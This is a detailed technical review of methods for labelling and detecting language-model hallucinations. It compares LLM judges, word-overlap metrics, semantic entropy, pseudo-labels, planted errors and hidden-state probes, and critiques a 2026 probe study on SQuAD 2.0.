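The entailment model flagged 94 percent of the good answers, almost as many as GPT-5.4 at its highest rate. Its best threshold was 0.01, the lowest nonzero value the team tried, which raised kappa only to between 0.217 and 0.395. BERTScore flagged many good answers and missed many bad ones.

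ROUGE-L missed almost half of the hallucinations, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* found that it flags too many answers, because the two studies used different thresholds. The earlier study set the threshold at 0.3, where ROUGE-L accepted only 29.0 percent of Mistral's zero-shot TriviaQA answers, while the judge accepted 64.8 percent. The thresholds that agreed best with the Helsinki labels were far lower, at 0.06 for Llama's answers, 0.07 for Gemma's and 0.03 for Mistral's.

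The formula 2L/(m + n) shows why the thresholds had to be so low. These models received no instruction to be brief, and a correct 48-word answer to a question with a one-word reference scores 2/49, or 0.04. The threshold must be below 0.04 for that answer to pass. But at 0.03, a single shared word is enough whenever the two texts total fewer than 67 words. If the reference is "In the summer of 1914", a 50-word answer that gives the wrong year will pass because it contains "the". So will a long answer that names the right city but puts it on the wrong river. On Mistral's answers, the best threshold produced 6 false positives and 83 false negatives.

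No threshold avoids both problems, because the score mixes the answer's length with its content. Lowering it only changes which kind of error is more common. Mistral's answers tended to be longer than the other models' answers, so its best threshold was the lowest.

### How well the judges' scores generalise

The main annotator's verdict was the standard for all 900 answers, and the two annotators did not review disputed cases together. They disagreed on 9.7 percent of the answers they both labelled. The labels from GPT-5 mini with the step-by-step factual prompt differed from the main annotator's on about 13 percent. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be the annotator's. Valjakka and colleagues didn't record how often the annotators had to look beyond the reference.

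Long answers were harder to label. The team had capped answers at 96 or 128 tokens, which cut off 258 of the 900. Under the factual prompt, GPT-5 mini's kappa was 0.80 on complete answers and 0.53 on the cut-off ones, while the two people's agreement fell only from 0.83 to 0.75. Missing endings explain only part of the decline, since the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens but on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

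The questions were all in English with short reference answers, and the models that answered them were small. The size of the effect probably depends on the answering style, since both definitions would give the same label to a one-word answer such as "Paris". Larger models may also make subtler errors, which would be harder for a judge to catch if it could no longer flag every unsupported detail.

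Other researchers report much higher agreement between judges and people. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a human annotator agreed with the judge on 98.0 percent of answers to questions with a single correct answer, 99.3 percent for questions with several correct answers, and 100 percent for ambiguous questions. But the annotator followed the same guidelines as the judge, so this comparison shows that the judge applies the guidelines as a person would but doesn't check whether they suit the purpose.

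*Max-pooling Network Revisited* reports that GPT-5 mini's labels agreed with human labels on 95.3 percent of 1,853 TruthfulQA examples. GPT-5 mini missed 0.46 percent of the incorrect answers and flagged 8.5 percent of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. The study used the human labels that came with the dataset because checking enough of its own model output by hand wasn't feasible. Agreement may therefore be lower on the longer answers used to train the detectors.

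### When the source text is the standard

Faithfulness is the right criterion for some tasks. Someone who asks for a summary of an article wants to know what the article contains, so a true fact from elsewhere is still an error. The same applies when a program retrieves documents and a model answers from them, especially if the answer cites its sources. For this reason, Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to general questions with short references. On a summary, their factual prompt would produce the wrong labels, because it would accept every true addition, even though the article doesn't contain it.

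Judges can do this kind of checking fairly well when each decision is narrow, though long documents make it harder. *FACTUM* (2026), which studies false citations in answers based on retrieved text, asked its judge, Llama-3.1-70B, only whether a source supports a given statement. On 100 of these decisions, two people agreed at an average kappa of 0.71, and the judge agreed with them at 0.68. Changing the randomness of the judge's output altered fewer than 1.5 percent of the labels.

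*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with an entailment-based classifier trained on dialogue, using five sets of human-labelled replies to be checked against supplied information. The measure was F1, averaged over both labels in proportion to their frequency. GPT-4 averaged 0.74 and the classifier 0.67, while guessing gives between 0.50 and 0.56. The classifier scored higher than GPT-4 on two of the three sets from the dialogue benchmark Begin, but fell to about the level of guessing on the two from HaluEval. GPT-4's main advantage was that it worked tolerably well on all five sets, with a lowest score of 0.66.

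Human labels for faithfulness can be too lenient. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) re-examined summaries from two datasets where the original labels conflicted with those from language models. Two people reviewed 41 conflicts from one dataset and 100 from the other, and judged the summary to be hallucinated in 83 percent of the first group and 73 percent of the second. The models' measured accuracy rose with the revised labels. The reviewers tended to choose "hallucinated" at any sign of inconsistency, so the revised labels may reflect a stricter reading of the rule as well as corrected mistakes.

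## Labels from the model's own samples and from planted errors

Researchers can also label answers without checking them against the truth. They measure how much a model's answers to the same question disagree, infer labels from how answers cluster in the model's hidden states, or write an error into a correct text.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy relies on the tendency of invented answers to vary from one attempt to the next. A program has the model answer the same question several times, usually ten, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. An entailment model then sorts the answers by meaning. A new answer joins an existing group if it implies an answer in that group and that answer implies it in return. Otherwise it starts a group of its own. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

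H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. With natural logarithms, which give H in units called nats,

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10 = 2.30, and ten identical answers give 0. If the model says "Sydney" all ten times, H is 0, just as it would be for ten answers of "Canberra". A labeller that treats low entropy as a sign of a good answer will label this mistake 0, and drawing more samples won't help if the model keeps repeating it. The labeller can also mark a correct answer as hallucinated, because H is calculated for the question rather than for each answer. In the first example, "Canberra" and "Melbourne" both get the value 0.90, so a threshold below that marks both as hallucinated.

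Added detail can also raise the entropy of correct answers. "Paris, on the Seine" implies "Paris", but "Paris" doesn't imply "on the Seine", so a strict entailment model would put them in separate groups. Five answers of each kind would have an entropy of 0.69, although all ten are right.

Repeated mistakes should be most common on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) reports that semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.73 on TriviaQA and 0.62 on TruthfulQA for Llama 2 7B, and 0.70 and 0.52 for OPT-6.7b. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for Llama 3.1 8B but a higher AUC on TruthfulQA for Qwen2.5 7B, so misconceptions can't be the only influence.

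### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Ten extra answers per question make semantic entropy expensive to use. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, moved this cost to the training stage. For each training question, they had the model write one answer by always choosing the likeliest token, and they stored its hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers and computed H. (Their printed formula divides the size of each group by the number of groups. It should divide by the number of samples, or the shares wouldn't add up to 1.)

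To turn H into a label, they cut the range at the threshold that minimises

Σ_low (H_j − mean_low)² + Σ_high (H_j − mean_high)²,

where the first sum covers the questions below the threshold and the second those above it. This puts each value as close as possible to the average of its own side. Questions above the threshold get a 1 and the rest a 0. Finally, the team fitted a logistic regression, the same formula as the linear probe, to the hidden states of five neighbouring layers. They used 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for full sentences. No reference answer enters at any step. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, and a version that reads the last token of the question needs none.

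The probes predicted their own labels with an AUC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Kossen and colleagues think that the probe for Llama 2 7B scored very highly on the biomedical dataset BioASQ by recognising yes-or-no questions, which are common there and tend to have low entropy because their answers can have few different meanings. When they added a text containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, the same model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. Reassuringly, the probe's estimates fell as well, though it had never seen questions with such texts in training.

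The team then compared these probes with accuracy probes, which have the same design but are trained on correctness labels. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with the reference or, for full sentences, if GPT-4 labelled the two as having the same meaning. On new questions from the training dataset, the entropy probes' AUC ranged from 0.020 lower than the accuracy probes' to 0.028 higher, depending on the model and answer length. On other datasets, the entropy probes' AUC was higher in all six comparisons, by 0.022 to 0.105. Computing semantic entropy from ten samples still worked better than either kind of probe.

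Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons why uncertainty probes outperform accuracy probes on unfamiliar datasets. Uncertainty may be easier to read from hidden states than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. Accuracy probes may also learn which topics a model gets wrong in one dataset, and this helps little on another.

A later comparison had the opposite result. In *Shed-Hd*, Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's answers, which GPT-4o had compared with reference answers. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and good answers.

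| Probe | Test questions | BioASQ | TriviaQA | Jeopardy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | same dataset | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.698 |
| Entropy | same dataset | 0.605 | 0.645 | 0.656 |
| Accuracy | other dataset | 0.542 | 0.655 | 0.646 |
| Entropy | other dataset | 0.519 | 0.622 | 0.586 |

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because macro-F1, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold. The cut between high and low entropy need not match the share of wrong answers, which was between 58 and 67 percent here, so an entropy probe could rank answers well and still get a poor macro-F1. Vathul and colleagues also tested only one small model, with a single layer per probe, and used the probes as a baseline for their own detector. Their results don't replicate the earlier finding, but they are too limited to overturn it.

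Asking a model for its confidence takes less computation than drawing ten samples. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to check each statement step by step and say how likely it was to be correct. They used this number as the label to train a small network on the hidden states of the checking text. The network's accuracy was 90.4 percent on Azaria and Mitchell's statements and 68.4 percent on machine-written continuations of Wikipedia articles. When trained on the true labels, it reached 91.3 and 77.8 percent, so confidence was a poorer substitute on the harder material. Like semantic entropy, this method fails when the model is sure of a false statement, because the statement is then labeled as true.

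Srey and colleagues compared their method with MIND, which has a model continue a Wikipedia article and labels the continuation as hallucinated if its named entities don't match those in the real next sentence. A true sentence can fail this test. In their example, the model correctly writes that Marie Curie was the first woman to win the Davy Medal, but the article's next sentence is about something else. MIND's detector was about 70 percent accurate on held-out examples with labels of this kind, but only 51 to 54 percent accurate on three other datasets. Part of this drop may come from the test setup, in which the detector read hidden states from a different model than the one that wrote the text.

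### Pseudo-labels for unlabelled answers

A deployed model produces many answers that nobody has labelled. Pseudo-labelling assigns these answers provisional labels, usually from patterns in the model's hidden states, and then trains a detector on them.

Du and colleagues take the hidden state of each answer's last token and subtract the average over all answers. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of points varies most. With f for the centred hidden state, v_1 to v_k for the top k directions and σ_j for the amount of variation along v_j, an answer's score is

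ζ = (1/k) Σ σ_j (f·v_j)².

Answers that score above a threshold T become the hallucinated examples, the rest become the good ones, and a small network learns to separate them. This labelling assumes that hallucinations are a minority and lie far from the centre.

The labels can be wrong if the first assumption fails. Suppose good answers all lie at 0 along the main direction and hallucinated ones at 10. If 20 of 100 answers are hallucinated, the average is 2. The squared distance from it is 4 for good answers and 64 for hallucinated ones, so the labels are correct. If 80 are hallucinated, the average is 8 and every label is wrong. With an even split, both groups are 5 away from the average and the score can't separate them. Small models sometimes get most questions wrong. Kossen and colleagues counted only 38 percent of Llama 2 7B's short answers as correct on NQ-Open, and 24 percent on SQuAD.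 The main direction might also reflect topic or length, since the decomposition uses no information about truth.

Du and colleagues say that their method needs no human annotation. It may use no human labels, but tuning and testing it as they did takes human-written references. They chose the layer, k and T on 100 held-out question–answer pairs, and comparing settings by detection performance requires labels for those pairs. In their experiments, an answer counted as truthful if it scored above 0.5 against the reference on BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity between texts.

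On TruthfulQA, their detector for Llama 2 7B had an AUC of 0.786, compared with 0.810 for one trained on labels for every answer. The test set had only about 200 questions, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The method's results have varied between research groups. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, again with BLEURT as the standard, Park and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.762, while Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, measured 0.582.

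Park and colleagues' own method starts from a few labelled answers, 32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of three other datasets. They use these to train a single vector, which they add to every token's hidden state at one layer so that the final hidden states fall into two clusters, one for hallucinated answers and one for good ones. An unlabelled answer's distance from each cluster centre gives a first estimate of how likely it is to belong to the hallucinated cluster (p_hal) or the good one (p_good).

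To turn these estimates into labels, they use optimal transport, a method for distributing items among destinations at the lowest total cost. The destinations here are the two classes, and an assignment costs more the less likely the model considers it. There is also a quota, because the share of answers labelled as hallucinated must equal the share among the labelled examples. At their settings, the solution has the form

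q_hal/q_good = b (p_hal/p_good)^20,

where q is the new label, expressed as a probability, and b is adjusted until the quota is met. The exponent pushes most labels close to 0 or 1. With b = 1, for example, an estimate of 0.55 becomes a label of 0.98. The method then keeps the 128 answers whose labels agree best with the original estimates and trains again on these and the labelled examples.

The quota relies on the labelled examples having the same mix of classes as the unlabelled answers. With 32 examples, the mix is uncertain even if the sample is random. If 30 percent of all answers are hallucinated, the share in the sample has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a quota of 20 or 40 percent would not be unusual. Keeping only the most confident labels limits the resulting errors. Of the 128 labels the team kept, 95 percent were right on TruthfulQA and 89 percent on TriviaQA.

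For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, the pseudo-labels raised the AUC from 0.809 to 0.842, and labels for all the training answers would have given 0.855. Most of the performance therefore came from the 32 labelled examples. Validation used another 100 pairs, for a total of 132 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 164 for each of the other datasets. Park and colleagues suggest that people could feasibly label a set this small, but they too measured success by BLEURT.

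Yang and colleagues designed their detector for cases where only the question and the answer are available. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model picks criteria such as factual grounding, gives each a weight and a score from 1 to 10, and combines them into an overall score. Training rewards the model for matching a target score. The target, which they call a measure of "semantic consistency", comes from the BLEURT similarity between the answer and a human-verified reference, not from agreement between samples. A similarity of 0.73 becomes a target of 7, and an overall score of s then gets a reward of 1 − |s − 7|/9, so a score of 4 gets 0.67. The method uses no human labels of hallucination, but it needs a reference answer for every training question. Like the labellers based on word overlap and embeddings, it assumes that similarity to the reference indicates whether the answer is true.

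The team also repeated their TriviaQA comparison with ROUGE and with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as labellers. The table gives AUCs for answers by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | BLEURT | ROUGE | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria scoring | 0.863 | 0.892 | 0.804 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.785 | 0.872 | 0.800 |
| Added vector with optimal transport | 0.798 | 0.785 | 0.733 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.582 | 0.730 | 0.580 |
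| Perplexity | 0.806 | 0.855 | 0.538 |

Criteria scoring ranks first under all three labellers, but its lead over the 2023 probe shrinks from 0.077 with BLEURT to 0.004 with DeepSeek-V3. Perplexity's performance drops almost to chance. *The Illusion of Progress* found a similar sharp drop for perplexity on Mistral's answers when a judge replaced ROUGE-L.

### Planted errors

When researchers plant an error, they choose the label first and then write the text to match. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, made a false statement by taking an atomic number from the wrong row of a table. For FactCC, a 2019 model that checks news summaries, Kryściński and colleagues wrote rules that swapped names, numbers or pronouns in a correct sentence or inserted a "not". Rules like these can produce any number of examples, but only of the kinds of error the researchers thought of.

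A language model can plant more varied errors. For the question-answering part of HaluEval (2023), researchers instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to write wrong answers to questions that came with a short text. Half of the 20,000 examples in this part are hallucinated. Chen and colleagues warn that such labels are uncertain. A model may fail to produce the requested error, so a good answer gets labelled as hallucinated, and the supposedly good texts may contain hallucinations too. Planted errors can still be useful for auditing a labeller, provided someone confirms they are there.

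Chen and colleagues tested their fine-tuned detector on these question-answering examples and on two sets of natural errors, RAGTruth and their own Trivia+. In all three sets, an answer counts as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the supplied text. The judge in the table is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was prompted but not trained for this task. The last row gives the F1 of a detector that flags every answer, which is 2s/(1 + s), where s is the share of hallucinated answers.

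| | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Trivia+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | planted | natural | natural |
| Share hallucinated | 50% | 29% | 35% |
| F1, fine-tuned detector | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| F1, judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| F1, flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

HaluEval's larger share of hallucinations makes a high F1 easier to reach, but explains only part of the difference. Document length doesn't explain the rest. Trivia+ texts are far longer than HaluEval's, which average 344 characters, but the fine-tuned detector's F1 was still only 0.725 on Trivia+ examples with texts under 1,000 characters.

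The more likely explanation is that planted errors have recognisable features besides being wrong. When Chen and colleagues plotted embeddings of the examples in two dimensions, HaluEval's hallucinations were separate from its good answers, while the natural hallucinations in the other two sets were mixed in with the good answers. A model told to invent something may choose different words, or write at a different length, from one trying to answer. A natural hallucination comes from the same attempt to answer as a correct response, so it lacks these features. Training teaches a detector to use them, which would explain why fine-tuning scored 0.17 above the judge on HaluEval but 0.03 below it on Trivia+.

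These scores don't show how a detector trained on planted errors performs on natural ones, because the fine-tuned detector appears to have had training examples from each set. Chen and colleagues leave tests across datasets to future work. The nearest evidence is Lee and colleagues' pilot, where what a probe learned from ready-made texts didn't carry over to a model's own answers.

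## Training a detector on hidden states with automatic labels

A detector meant to catch a model's own mistakes should be trained on answers that model wrote, and automatic labellers can cheaply label thousands of them. In April 2026, Salehmohamed and colleagues had Llama 2 7B answer questions about short texts, labelled the answers without human annotators, and trained five probes on the model's hidden states.

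### From question to label

The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2018) created it by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions to an older set of answerable ones. Crowdworkers wrote each new question about a paragraph that doesn't answer it but does contain a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whale hunting and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A careless reader who is asked to name the treaty might name the Act. About a third of the training questions and half of the development questions are unanswerable. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7 did have an answer in the paragraph.

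Llama received each paragraph with its question and answered by always choosing the likeliest token. Salehmohamed and colleagues then labelled each answer twice. Their first labeller is a rule with three steps:

1. If the answer contains a reference answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the label is 0.
2. If it doesn't, a small encoder called MiniLM compares the answer with each reference. The label is 0 if the highest cosine similarity is at least 0.72, and 1 otherwise.
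3. Unanswerable questions have no reference, so the rule looks for a phrase such as "not enough information" or "cannot determine". The label is 0 if the answer contains one, and 1 otherwise.

The answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act" would get a 1 at the third step, but so would a correct refusal whose wording isn't on the phrase list. The first step passes any answer that contains the reference, whatever else it claims. The team chose the 0.72 threshold to balance precision and recall on a validation set, but doesn't say whose labels it used to measure them.

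The second labeller is a judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is about the same size as the model that wrote the answers. It judged whether the paragraph fully supports the answer, so the criterion is faithfulness, and it returned 0 or 1 with a reason. The paper summarises the judge's prompt but doesn't print it, so readers can't check its instructions for answers that are partial or that add true information not in the paragraph.

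The study trained its probes only on the verdicts of one 7-billion-parameter judge, although according to the abstract the framework combines substring matching, similarity and the judge. The team stored the rule's label next to each verdict but left combining the two for future work.

### Hidden states and the training loss

The team saved the hidden states of all 32 layers for every token of an answer. They padded answers shorter than 96 tokens with zeros and truncated longer ones, so each answer became a block of 32 × 96 × 4,096 numbers. That is about 12.6 million numbers, or 25 megabytes at two bytes each, and 15,000 answers take up almost 380 gigabytes.

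The probes trained on a weighted version of the usual loss,

−[w₁ y log p + w₀ (1 − y) log(1 − p)], with w₁ = N₀/N₁,

where N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of good and hallucinated answers in the training set. With 700 good answers, 300 hallucinated ones and w₀ = 1, w₁ is 2.33, and the two classes have the same total weight. This keeps a probe from achieving a low loss by passing nearly everything.

The weighting also distorts the probabilities. Suppose that a fraction q of the answers with a certain hidden state are hallucinated. The loss is then lowest at

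p = w₁q/(w₁q + 1 − q),

which is 0.50 for q = 0.30 in this example. The ranking of answers stays the same, so the AUC doesn't suffer, but someone who reads p as the chance of a hallucination will overestimate it. This probably contributed to the probes' poor calibration. On the held-out test, the average gap between a probe's confidence and its actual accuracy was between 0.10 and 0.21.

The team also used label smoothing, which replaces each label y with 0.95y + 0.025, so 1 becomes 0.975 and 0 becomes 0.025. These would be the average true labels if a random 2.5 percent of the labels in each class were wrong. Smoothing discourages extreme predictions, but it can't correct for a judge that repeatedly mislabels the same kind of answer.

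### Five probes

The simplest probe, the pooled network, averages all the hidden states of an answer into a single list of 4,096 numbers,

x = (1/(32 × 96)) Σ h,

where the sum runs over every layer and token position. A small neural network then turns x into a prediction. The layer-wise network averages only over tokens. It processes each layer's average separately and adds up the 32 results.

The other three are transformers, the type of network that language models use. A transformer updates each item in a sequence with information from all the others, and training determines how much comes from each. The global transformer treats the 32 × 96 = 3,072 hidden states as one long sequence, which gives 9.4 million pairs to compare. The hierarchical transformer first compares tokens within each layer, then summarises each layer and compares the 32 summaries, which reduces the number of pairs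 to about 300,000. The cross-layer attention probe first combines the layers at each token position, then compares positions.

In the table, cross-validation means training on four fifths of a pool of 10,500 answers and testing on the remaining fifth, in rotation. The F1, accuracy and second AUC come from 5,000 separate test answers. The last column is the time the probe added to each answer in a benchmark of 50.

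| Probe | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, test | F1, test | Accuracy, test | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled network | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.532 | 0.671 | 1.3 ms |
| Layer-wise network | 0.800 | 0.807 | 0.603 | 0.751 | 1.6 ms |
| Global transformer | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.648 | 0.774 | 6.7 ms |
| Hierarchical transformer | 0.849 | 0.858 | 0.664 | 0.804 | 3.6 ms |
| Cross-layer attention | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.624 | 0.782 | 4.8 ms |

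Even the slowest probe added less than 0.2 percent to the time Llama took to generate an answer. The transformers clearly outperformed the two simpler networks. The order of the best two reversed between cross-validation and the test, so the difference between them is too small to rank them.

Salehmohamed and colleagues also report that later layers separate hallucinated from good answers better than earlier ones, but they give no scores for individual layers. They inferred this from the layer-wise network, which trains all its layers together. A layer's weight therefore depends on what the other layers contribute and doesn't measure how well that layer would do alone. Lee and colleagues tested layers one at a time, on other data, and found the best ones near the middle. For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have 32 layers each, the best layer was between the 12th and the 16th. Their probes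 had an average AUC of 0.952 at the best layer and 0.918 at the last.

### What an AUC of 0.858 measures

Mistral labeled both the training and test answers. An AUC of 0.858 means that when Mistral labeled one answer hallucinated and another good, the hierarchical transformer gave the first a higher score 86 percent of the time. If Mistral tends to label answers with a certain kind of unsupported claim as good, a probe that makes the same mistake gets a higher AUC.

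Salehmohamed and colleagues don't report how often the two labellers disagreed, though this would have been an easy first check. They say only that the disagreements often involved answers that resembled a reference but went beyond the paragraph, and that the hidden states of these answers varied more. They take the extra variation as a sign that the model's internal state reflects the ambiguity. But a more varied mix of questions among the disagreements could produce the same pattern.

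The share of answers labelled hallucinated is also missing, though the published scores narrow it down. If e is the share of all answers that a probe gets wrong, the share that it correctly flags is

F1 × e/(2(1 − F1)),

and the hallucinations it misses add somewhere between 0 and e. For the hierarchical transformer, e is 0.196, so the total share of hallucinated answers lies between 19 and 39 percent. Only values from 21 to 39 percent fit all five probes, assuming that each F1 and accuracy come from the same threshold. A detector that flags nothing would then have an accuracy of 0.61 to 0.79. The best probe's 0.804 could be a large improvement on that or almost none.

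The paper compares its probes with simpler methods that measure how closely an answer resembles the reference. The simpler methods had AUCs of only 0.41 to 0.42, which the team presents as support for reading hidden states. But an AUC below 0.5 means that a method ranks answers in the wrong order more often than not. The team probably counted high similarity as a sign of hallucination. Reversing the order gives AUCs of 0.58 to 0.59.

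Even the reversed figures don't make a fair comparison, because unanswerable questions have no reference answer to measure similarity against. A correct refusal and an invented answer would presumably get the same default score. Results for answerable questions alone would show how well similarity works when there is a reference answer. They would also help explain the low figures, since the labelling rule uses the same kind of similarity. If similarity predicted the judge's verdicts poorly even on answerable questions, the labelling rule and the judge must often disagree.

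The same comparison mislabels the best probe's other results. It lists an F1 of 0.706 and an accuracy of 0.664, but in the main results 0.706 is the area under the precision–recall curve, 0.664 is the F1, and the accuracy is 0.804. The paper also describes a dataset of 15,000 answers, but its 10,500 training and 5,000 test answers add up to 15,500. Neither mistake affects the AUCs.

### Length and unanswerable questions

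A probe can agree with the judge without detecting unsupported claims, if it recognises something else that tends to accompany them. Answer length is one candidate, since *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers tend to be longer even when a judge supplies the labels. The pooled network appears to have easy access to length. Its formula divides by 96 token positions for every answer, but the padded positions contain only zeros. For an answer of n tokens, this gives

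x = (n/96) × (average of the real hidden states).

The average for a 48-token answer is therefore scaled down to half its true value, and the average for a 6-token answer to a sixteenth, so the size of x indicates the answer's length. The same is true of the layer-wise network. The team's code may skip the padding, but the formulas as written include it.

A simple check is to measure how well length alone predicts the labels. Lee and colleagues did this for their three datasets and got AUCs of 0.511 to 0.610, far below their probes' AUCs. Removing the effect of length from the hidden states changed the probes' AUCs by at most 0.003. Salehmohamed and colleagues do not report this check.

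A detector might also use whether a question has an answer as a shortcut, since hidden states carry this information before the model writes anything. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. They scored new questions by how far their hidden states lay along it. On four datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes was 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.82 for Gemma 3 12B. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) had already trained linear classifiers for the same task.

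An invented example shows how much this could contribute. Suppose a third of the questions are unanswerable, and the judge labels 70 percent of the answers to those questions as hallucinated, but only 10 percent of the other answers. Overall, 30 percent of the answers are labelled hallucinated. A detector that only recognised unanswerable questions would flag 78 percent of these answers and 14 percent of the rest, for an AUC of 0.82. That is higher than the AUCs of the pooled and layer-wise networks, even though this detector ignores the answer. Scoring the probes separately on answerable and unanswerable questions would reveal such a shortcut, but the paper gives only combined results.

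Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) use a stricter test in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*. They sample ten answers to each question and compute the AUC only from pairs of answers to the same question. A detector whose score depends only on the question gives both answers in a pair the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. They also keep all the answers to a question together in either the training data or the test data, because a detector can otherwise do better on questions it was trained on.

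The table gives Sharma and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA. Every TyDiQA question comes with a passage that contains its answer. The labels are based on similarity to reference answers, measured by ROUGE-L and BLEURT. LOTUS is the team's own detector, and HARP and ACT-ViT are earlier detectors that read hidden states.

| Detector | TruthfulQA, all pairs | TruthfulQA, same question | TyDiQA, all pairs | TyDiQA, same question |
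|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.775 | 0.678 | 0.799 | 0.827 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.819 |
| LOTUS | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.881 |

On TruthfulQA, part of each detector's performance came from recognising risky questions, and HARP's performance fell the most without this ability. All three detectors still did much better than chance, so hidden states must also contain information about the particular answer. The SQuAD study can't separate these two effects because it has only one answer per question.

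### Is a simple probe enough?

Salehmohamed and colleagues interpret the rise from 0.744 for the pooled network to 0.858 for the hierarchical transformer as a sign that the signal is spread across layers and tokens, and that combining them takes a complex probe. Lee and colleagues argue that a regularised linear probe is enough.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on about 30,000 ready-made texts from TruthfulQA, HaluEval's dialogues and FaithDial, another dialogue dataset. Their probe, a strongly regularised logistic regression on the last token's hidden state, had an average AUC of 0.952. Without regularisation, the AUC was 0.928.

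Their explanation starts from the average hidden state of each class, μ₁ for hallucinated texts and μ₀ for good ones. The difference δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is a direction, and scoring each text by h·δ alone gives an AUC of 0.834. A better linear score takes into account that some directions vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to hallucination. The classical formula for this is

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where the matrix Σ (here not a sum) describes how the numbers in a hidden state vary together within a class. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of the noisy directions. But for hidden states of 4,096 numbers, Σ has more than 8 million distinct entries, too many to estimate well from a few thousand texts. Lee and colleagues therefore used shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. It raised the AUC to 0.920 and closed 73 percent of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. They conclude that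 complex probes mostly struggle with this estimation problem instead of finding structure that a linear probe would miss.

They also removed δ from the hidden states and found that the AUC fell to 0.499, which they present as proof that the signal depends on it. This result is less informative than it seems, because once the two classes have the same average, the loss of a logistic regression is lowest when w is zero, so a linear probe has to fall to chance. A non-linear probe might still tell the classes apart. The better evidence is their comparison with a neural network of 256 units, whose AUC was within 0.002 of the linear probe's in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

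Lee and colleagues then built twelve more elaborate detectors, each testing a particular idea rather than reproducing a full published system. Eleven could run on the same comparison, with AUCs from 0.680 to 0.890. The team also trained one published design from its original code, the probe from *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025), which combines hidden states from the whole network. Its AUC was 0.928, while simply averaging the predictions of linear probes on five layers gave 0.954.

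*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also supports using simple probes. It compared a linear probe with a small neural network in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the network's AUC was never more than 0.01 higher than the probe's.

Results on generated answers are more mixed. *ICR Probe* (2025) tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer. The table compares its AUC with that of Azaria and Mitchell's network, which reads a single layer.

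| Dataset | Detector | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Single-layer network | 0.718 | 0.693 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD | ICR Probe | 0.814 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | Single-layer network | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | ICR Probe | 0.800 | 0.768 | 0.733 |

The cross-layer method was better by 0.05 to 0.10 on SQuAD but worse for two of the three models on TriviaQA. Lee and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.578 for the same method on their ready-made texts, though they acknowledge that it was designed for use during generation. They also mention that *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) found neural networks better than linear probes at flagging single tokens in free text.

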